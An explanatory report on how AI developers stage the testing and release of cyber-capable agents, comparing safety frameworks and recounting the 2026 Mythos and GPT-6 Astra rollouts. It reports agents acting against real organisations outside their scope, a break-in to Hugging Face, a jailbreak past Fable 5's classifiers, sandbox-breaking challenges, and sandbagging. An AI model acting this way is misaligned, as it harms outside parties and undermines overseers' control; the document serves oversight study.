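# Staged testing and release of AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks

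## The stages between a sealed test and open release

A cyber-capable agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line and a web browser, to carry out part or all of a cyberattack by itself. Developers usually introduce such agents in stages. They first test a new model in isolation, then let it attack simulated networks, then let a limited group use it on real systems, and finally open it to ordinary customers. A gate is the decision that lets a model move to the next stage, together with the evidence required for that decision.

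The agents became much more capable during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulation of a company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as a test. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI has built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models got in on every run they completed, although the network has stronger security controls and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The job was easier than a real intrusion because no security team was watching and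 a setup error gave the model a head start.

Zero Energy is a made-up company, but Astra can break real software too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a test on a widely used web browser. Astra was given the source code, common debugging tools and a prompt stating the goal. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the published browser's protections. Adapting the attack to the official stable release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of an operating-system kernel, the core program that governs everything else on a computer, within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current commercial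 software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised control or data; IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's policy paper, likens it to a crowbar. Defenders want agents that can find zero-days and write exploits, because nobody can fix a flaw until someone finds it, and a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw should take priority over others. After the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. An intruder could have used the same work to break in. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body of AI developers, calls such capabilities "inherently dual-use"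 for this reason. A developer who removed them from a model would also take them from defenders, so most of the debate is about who gets access, when, and with what protections.

### The four stages

In a sealed test, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. The targets may be real programs, but they are copies that nobody depends on. A typical example is ExploitGym, a public set of 869 challenges. Each challenge supplies a program, its source code and a demonstration that a known flaw exists, and the agent scores only if it runs its own code on the target and retrieves a hidden string of text. For Astra, OpenAI used a version that stays offline throughout and blocks the installation of new software, partly to leave the agent fewer ways out of the sandbox.

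A cyber range is a simulated network of made-up targets for practising and measuring attacks. The agent has to chain many different steps, whereas a sealed test often sets a single problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A range may be connected to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes range tests in July 2026 in which the agents had open internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. AISI has since tightened controls on that access and now monitors runs as they happen, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

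Restricted live access is use that touches real systems or the open internet but is limited to approved users, targets or actions. Its main form is trusted access, a programme that gives verified defenders a more permissive version of a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two tiers that OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, had in August. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specially for work such as finding zero-days and building chains of exploits. This stage also includes a developer's own staff using an unreleased model for daily work. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a period before making it more widely available to its engineers as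 a coding agent.

In a general release, ordinary customers can use the model with the developer's safeguards switched on. Safeguards are measures against harm by a model, such as trained refusals, monitoring, account bans, and classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block forbidden requests and outputs. With Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations that involve cybersecurity or biology, and a second model reasons about those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI found that with the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

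| Stage | Are the targets real? | What the network allows | Safeguards | Who instructs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Sometimes real software, but only isolated copies | Nothing outside the sandbox | Usually off or lowered | The developer's staff or outside evaluators |
| Cyber range | No: made-up organisations | The simulated network, and sometimes the internet | Usually off or lowered | The developer's staff or outside evaluators |
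| Restricted live access | Yes, within an approved scope | Real systems, often the open internet | Partly lifted for approved defenders; monitoring stays on | Approved defenders, or the developer's staff |
| General release | Yes: whatever a customer's agent can reach | The open internet | On | Any customer |

Tests and releases do not always fit the stages in the table. OpenAI's browser test took place in a laboratory, on the company's own copies of the software, but Astra had web access throughout. Models also do not always go through the stages in order. OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, 2026, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result, from the hardest range test on record for that model, on December 1. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, in November, after Astra's general release, but restricted access to it. *OpenAI debuts new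 cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

A single model can be at two stages at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice published two days before the launch, promised Astra to the public but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. A stage therefore describes a configuration (a model, its safeguards and its users) more accurately than it describes a model. A developer may learn little about one configuration from evidence that another is safe.

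### Why the early tests run with safeguards off

Evaluators lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same as one that cannot. Refusals can lower a score substantially. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The second figure is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

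The hidden ability matters because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt or method that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Somebody who stole a copy of the model could run it without the developer's classifiers. Testers therefore test for the worst case, a practice AISI describes as common across the field. They turn the classifiers off, and in its own ranges AISI also gives the model internet access.

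The most dangerous configuration of a model therefore runs in the earliest stages, when the developer knows least about its abilities and isolation is nearly all that protects outsiders. A criminal who opens an account after general release has to get past refusals, classifiers and monitoring, while an agent in a sealed test has to get past the sandbox. Isolation can fail for mundane reasons. In an August notice about outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told models they had no internet access during an exercise, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

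### Two dangers

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around two dangers. One is misuse, in which people direct the agent to build exploits or attack systems they have no right to access. The other is unauthorised action by the agent, which can happen even when nobody intends harm.

Whether an action is unauthorised depends on the agent's scope, which is the set of systems it is allowed to touch and actions it is allowed to take. Scopes are hard to write. In AISI's July tests, the prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but it gave no rules for using the open internet, which the agents could also access. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations online while pursuing a goal inside the simulated networks. The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing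 AI models, during another cyber test.

Sealed tests and ranges mostly expose the second danger, harm the agent does without being told to. They have no outside users, so unless an employee goes rogue or a thief gets in, they give only indirect evidence about misuse. A high score shows how much a criminal would stand to gain, and testers can try jailbreaks, but real attackers have more time and more accounts. The threat model in OpenAI's system card includes people who split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. A developer probably cannot learn how common that is without real customers.

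Restricted live access exposes both dangers, misuse and agent error, on a small scale. Someone may steal an approved account, or an approved user may point the agent at a system outside the agreed scope. The agent may also stray outside that scope on its own, and because it now works on live systems, it can do real harm. General release adds many unvetted users, and with them most of the opportunity for misuse. It also adds far more hours of agents running ordinary tasks, any of which could go wrong without bad intent.

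A misuse classifier checks whether a request or an answer is forbidden, so it helps little if the request was innocent but the agent departed from the user's instructions while carrying it out. For that case, OpenAI added a separate monitor to Astra. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of such a departure, and it can pause or end the task. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs while the agent is working.

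### Four arguments for moving on

At a gate, a developer needs some argument that the next stage will be safe enough. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sorted such arguments into four types. The system may be unable to cause serious harm (inability), outside measures may prevent it from doing so (control), it may be able to cause harm but not do so (trustworthiness), or a credible AI adviser may vouch that it is safe (deference). The paper judged the AI systems of its day far from credible enough for deference. Staged release also has to distinguish two kinds of control, containment during a test and safeguards on a product. A developer who wants to move a cyber-capable agent to the next stage can therefore argue that it cannot do serious harm, that it is contained, that its safeguards hold, or that it can be trusted to keep to its scope.

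Inability is the most convenient argument, because it rules out both dangers at once and evaluators have established ways of testing for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on this argument and that it would stop holding as models improved. It largely no longer holds for Astra, which OpenAI places at Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A narrower claim remains, that Astra cannot breach the best-defended systems. Irregular saw no fully hardened target fall, which supports that claim, but an attack on the stable release succeeded in OpenAI's own browser test, which counts against it.

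Containment can justify testing an agent but not releasing it, since an agent with real customers is no longer contained. It also depends on the agent being unable to break its sandbox. OpenAI set Astra 22 challenges on software of the kinds that help to confine agents inside the company. Astra solved 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one. This was not an escape, because further layers stand behind that software, including hardened virtual machines, but a containment argument that was sound for Sol would need to be checked again for Astra.

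A developer justifies selling a model that would be dangerous without safeguards by claiming that the safeguards work. This claim mainly addresses misuse, and testing cannot prove it. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can show that the jailbreaks they tried failed, but not that every other jailbreak would fail.

Trust in the agent addresses the other danger, that it will act without being told to, but does not prevent misuse, since a criminal would also want an agent that faithfully follows instructions. It is also the hardest of the four arguments to establish. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Yet restricted live access depends heavily on this argument, because trusted access lifts some of the misuse safeguards. Vetting users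 partly replaces those safeguards, but it does not affect what the agent does on its own on a live network. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* accordingly describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, as well as better at finding flaws.

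## What developers' safety frameworks require at each stage

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. Nine of them use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protections become mandatory. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that all its members' frameworks name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be difficult.

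Developers' safety frameworks mainly govern releasing a model and protecting its weights (the files that make up the trained model) from theft. OpenAI's also has rules for models still in development. The main frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not state what results a model needs to move from a sealed test to a cyber range, or from a range to live systems.

Developers revise these documents often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI was still using that version's definitions in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published on April 17. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was the company's fifth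 version in less than five months.

### Which abilities count as dangerous

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (those whose owners have taken care to make them difficult to attack) or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

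A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given "only a high level desired goal", it can devise new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

At the High level of OpenAI's framework, familiar attacks become cheaper and more frequent. At the Critical level, attacks with "no ready precedent" become possible, and someone acting alone might cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems. The whole framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

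Whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on how OpenAI reads words such as "reasonably hardened" and "many". Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary from the month the framework came out, criticised the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as apparently very hard to reach. It also suggested that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work. The definition of High could cover that case, since it introduces automation with the word "including", but only if OpenAI chose to read it that way. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

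Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, which describe what a model can do, this one is defined by how much more damage attackers could do with the model. A model that coached people through attacks without automating anything could therefore qualify. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the damage, which depends on who the attackers are and how well their victims defend themselves. In April Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe, though it has not set one for cyber.

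Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by an earlier version, 2.2. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy legal requirements. In December 2025 Anthropic said that this framework had a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 accordingly puts the cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

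A cyber-capable agent can still come under the Responsible Scaling Policy through the misalignment threshold. That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. According to the system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incident disclosures about models' behavior in cyber evaluations. But an agent that went outside its test environment and broke into one company's website would do far less harm than the threshold describes.

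Four other large developers also covered cyberattacks in the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025:

- Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Cybersecurity was one of its two risk areas, alongside chemical and biological risks.
- Microsoft rated offensive cyber capability as low, medium, high or critical, using descriptions instead of scores.
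- Amazon set Critical Capability Thresholds, one of them for offensive cyber operations, and promised safeguards once evaluations showed that a model had crossed one.
- xAI included cyber weapons under malicious use and relied more than most on numerical benchmarks.

### What evidence decides

The cyber definitions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not specify a test or a passing score. OpenAI runs quick evaluations that it can repeat for every new model, and occasionally conducts deeper studies to check whether the quick ones are reliable. Because a model may sandbag, or perform worse in a test than it would in real use, OpenAI must either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The August finding on Astra was based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a lower standard than proof, so a developer that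 uses it will sometimes impose protections on a model that did not need them.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results, along with expert opinion, against an alert threshold. DeepMind sets this threshold below the capability level it considers dangerous, so that it can flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal and external experts analyse how close it is to the dangerous level, and staff draw up a response plan. The plan usually calls for stronger protections, but it may include changing the alert threshold if staff judge the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant. A later version of the model needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine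 the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because predefined tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide this. Microsoft similarly preferred qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is at an early stage.

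Cyber testing offers some support for this argument. Astra has already beaten AISI's hardest network, so a threshold defined by success there could not distinguish Astra from a stronger model. The drawback is that a company decides what its threshold means after it has seen the model and knows what a delay would cost. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind likewise warns that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Outsiders can check such judgements only to the extent that the company publishes its evidence and reasoning.

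### What must then be in place

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with security controls during development, have safeguards against misuse before any external deployment, and have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The misalignment safeguards address the danger that the agent will act without permission. OpenAI reasons that a model with High cyber ability that could also work alone for long periods might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring around it, and the company would then lose its ability to track every other risk. It therefore plans to require a report on the misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical. Stein-Perlman approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance they had to provide.

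OpenAI's framework sets requirements during development for models at the Critical level because a model that capable can do serious damage before release. A check just before release would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights, an employee had misused the model, or the model had attacked the systems it runs on. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets of an attack.

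When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements but continued those that did. In its notices that month, it listed many new controls but did not present them as the Critical standard. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether a model counts as Critical when that level "cannot be ruled out", and on whether a list of controls amounts to a standard.

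OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls that extend the company's rules much further into the testing stages. Any workload that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox, and OpenAI has separated the riskier workloads from the internet so that one breach should not be enough to reach it. Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

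Google DeepMind's rules for cyber misuse apply later, at external deployment, and explicitly exempt internal use and further development. A model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk on the inability argument alone. If a model reaches the cyber threshold, the company must show that its safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

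The security requirement in Google DeepMind's framework covers development. For the cyber threshold, it recommends "Security level 2+", which is the second level of a scale devised by the research institute RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. State attackers might want such a model too, but Google DeepMind argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. The company may also use less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same standard.

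Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for unauthorised action by the agent, based on stealth (a model's ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment). A model that reaches this threshold gets periodic risk assessments, including of high-risk uses inside the company. A model may reach it without being good at hacking, or the reverse.

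According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

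Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was exceptional only at hacking would not trigger these commitments, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Among the other four companies, METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment at Meta and Microsoft, and for halting only deployment at Amazon and xAI. Meta committed to stopping development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

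### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models behind the thresholds and reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

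Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They approve a Risk Report every three to six months and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers' models already create. When deciding on a launch, Anthropic also considers outside testers' findings on cyber risks and the other risks in its compliance framework.

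Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the people or committee. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement overall, but describes its governance section as thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 |
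| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | None; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence |
| Deciding evidence | Repeated evaluations, deeper studies, expert judgement | Early warning evaluations, alert thresholds, expert judgement | No cyber test specified |
| Needed before release | Misuse safeguards, from High upward | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case | No cyber requirement |
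| Needed earlier | At High, security controls, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; at Critical, a halt until standards exist | Security level 2+ or a level judged adequate; no misuse safeguards for internal use | No cyber requirement; misalignment risks of some internal models go into Risk Reports |
| Final decision | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

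### The moves between tests

All three frameworks treat tests mainly as evidence about whether a model is safe to release, and none has a provision for requiring permission to run a test. A developer could follow any of them closely and still have no written rule on whether a model that did well in a sandbox may be tested in a range with internet access.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both written provisions that make it easier to give a model to people they trust. Google DeepMind may skip its formal capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has already reached a critical level, that finding must include a safety case. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model's protections had to pass intensive red-teaming before general access, but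 Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring for safety testing, internal use and sufficiently trusted users. These provisions are sensible as far as misuse goes, but neither requires a test of whether the agent will stay within its scope when trusted people use it on a live network.

OpenAI's August measures come closer to setting a condition for moving to the next stage. The company put its largest planned training run on hold and started with smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, and to gather more evidence of alignment before going further. But it did not state how much evidence would be enough. Its other new rules specify how to run a dangerous test but not what result would justify a more dangerous one. They also bind OpenAI more tightly than the outside organisations that run higher-risk evaluations, for which it promised "recommended security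 controls".

Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to test a model before it knows which threshold the model has reached. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after several days of evaluations, and only then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, so the tests that revealed the danger took place before the strictest rules applied. Google DeepMind's assessment is due before the first external deployment, so a model could go through many range tests first. An alert threshold could help because it is meant to give early warning, but the framework leaves the response to staff and does not link it to test conditions.

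There are reasons to leave the order of tests open, but they do not justify letting a developer give an agent more access without any stated evidence. The risk of each stage varies from case to case, and a cyber range with open internet access may be more dangerous than a vetted engineer's use of the model on a single server. A fixed order could also delay the measurements that the thresholds depend on. OpenAI and AISI both tightened their testing rules after agents had already reached real systems in July.

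### One model under two frameworks

Suppose a developer has trained a new model. In sealed tests, it built working attacks without help on three of ten well-defended programs that hospitals and power companies depend on. It has not shown that it can invent a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Experts think it would help a criminal group cause severe harm. The developer wants to continue training it, let 2,000 engineers use it for coding, give 20 security companies a version with fewer refusals, and eventually sell it to the public.

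Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership must first decide whether three programs count as "many". If they do, the model is Critical, and training has to stop until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security would be enough. If they don't, the model is probably High. Training can then continue under security controls, but the engineers have to wait for safeguards against misalignment. Because the 20 companies are external users, safeguards against misuse must also be ready for them, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether vetting makes up for the missing refusals.

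The number of programs has no special importance under Google DeepMind's framework. The harm the experts consider likely suggests that the model has reached the cyber threshold. Training can continue if security is at the recommended level or the developer considers it adequate. The engineers can start using the model without safeguards against cyber misuse, but the developer would have to assess high-risk internal uses if the model had also reached the stealth threshold. The developer needs a safety case before giving the model to the security companies, and the small number of users would count in favour of release. An equally capable public model with weaker safeguards would also count in favour, both at this stage and when the developer wanted to sell the model to the public.

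OpenAI's rules are stricter than Google DeepMind's for this model, especially before release. They could be looser for a model that builds no exploits itself but teaches thousands of amateurs to carry out attacks. Google DeepMind's threshold would cover that model if the expected harm were severe, while OpenAI's would cover it only if the company decided that good teaching "removes existing bottlenecks" even though people still carried out the attacks.

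## How Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra were released in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a model in 2026 that they judged too dangerous to release in the usual way. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and nine weeks later it released a model of similar strength with new safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. It launched Astra 27 days later but held back the strongest cyber functions.

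### Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, set out who would get Mythos Preview. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic had no plans for a general release.

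The main reason was the model's ability to find security flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It wanted defenders to start early because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic did not cite a capability threshold.

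Outsiders could check only part of this. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known in April without giving attackers the details. These disclosures are good evidence that the model was dangerous. The announcement includes much less about why it was safe for some 50 organisations to run the model on software that people depend on. A separate system card covers the model's safety properties, and the case for giving these organisations access seems to rest mostly on who they were.

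Anthropic intended to release models of this class eventually. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model first, because mistakes with a less capable model would matter less.

### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to its Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 doesn't have the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic expected partners to find it about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Sixty-three days after its April decision to withhold these abilities from the public, Anthropic was relying only on classifiers and other safeguards to keep the public from using them.

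Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the release came from a company that had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic said the safeguards had improved. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. It had also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, which let it release the model without waiting for more precise ones. On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

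Most of the evidence in the launch announcement concerned misuse. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much. The announcement also covered the danger that the agent would act without permission, citing an automated assessment that found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

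### Fable 5 goes offline after three days

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

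In Anthropic's later tests, every model, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration. The Amazon report was therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But it did show that, three days after launch, users could get past the classifiers to something Anthropic had meant to block.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because its users were few and known. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick,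 described having worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

Restricted access widened more slowly. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, which by then included Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved into a level called Specialized Access.

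### OpenAI's earlier restricted models

OpenAI had treated models as High capability in cybersecurity since February, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex. It released those models to the public with safeguards and made separate, more permissive versions for defenders. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a vetted group of vendors and researchers a week after the Glasswing announcement. OpenAI also said it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* described a limited release of that model. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on August 10. Axios noted that OpenAI had only just announced that it was delaying Astra.

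### Astra inside OpenAI

Astra's delay began before anyone called the model Critical. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

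On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and published that conclusion the next day. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included stronger isolation and monitoring, as well as encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before its employees could begin a period of restricted internal use. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer requiring an agent to pass a test of its behaviour, not just its abilities, before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's system card does not give the passing mark or the length of the restricted period, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the requirement was.

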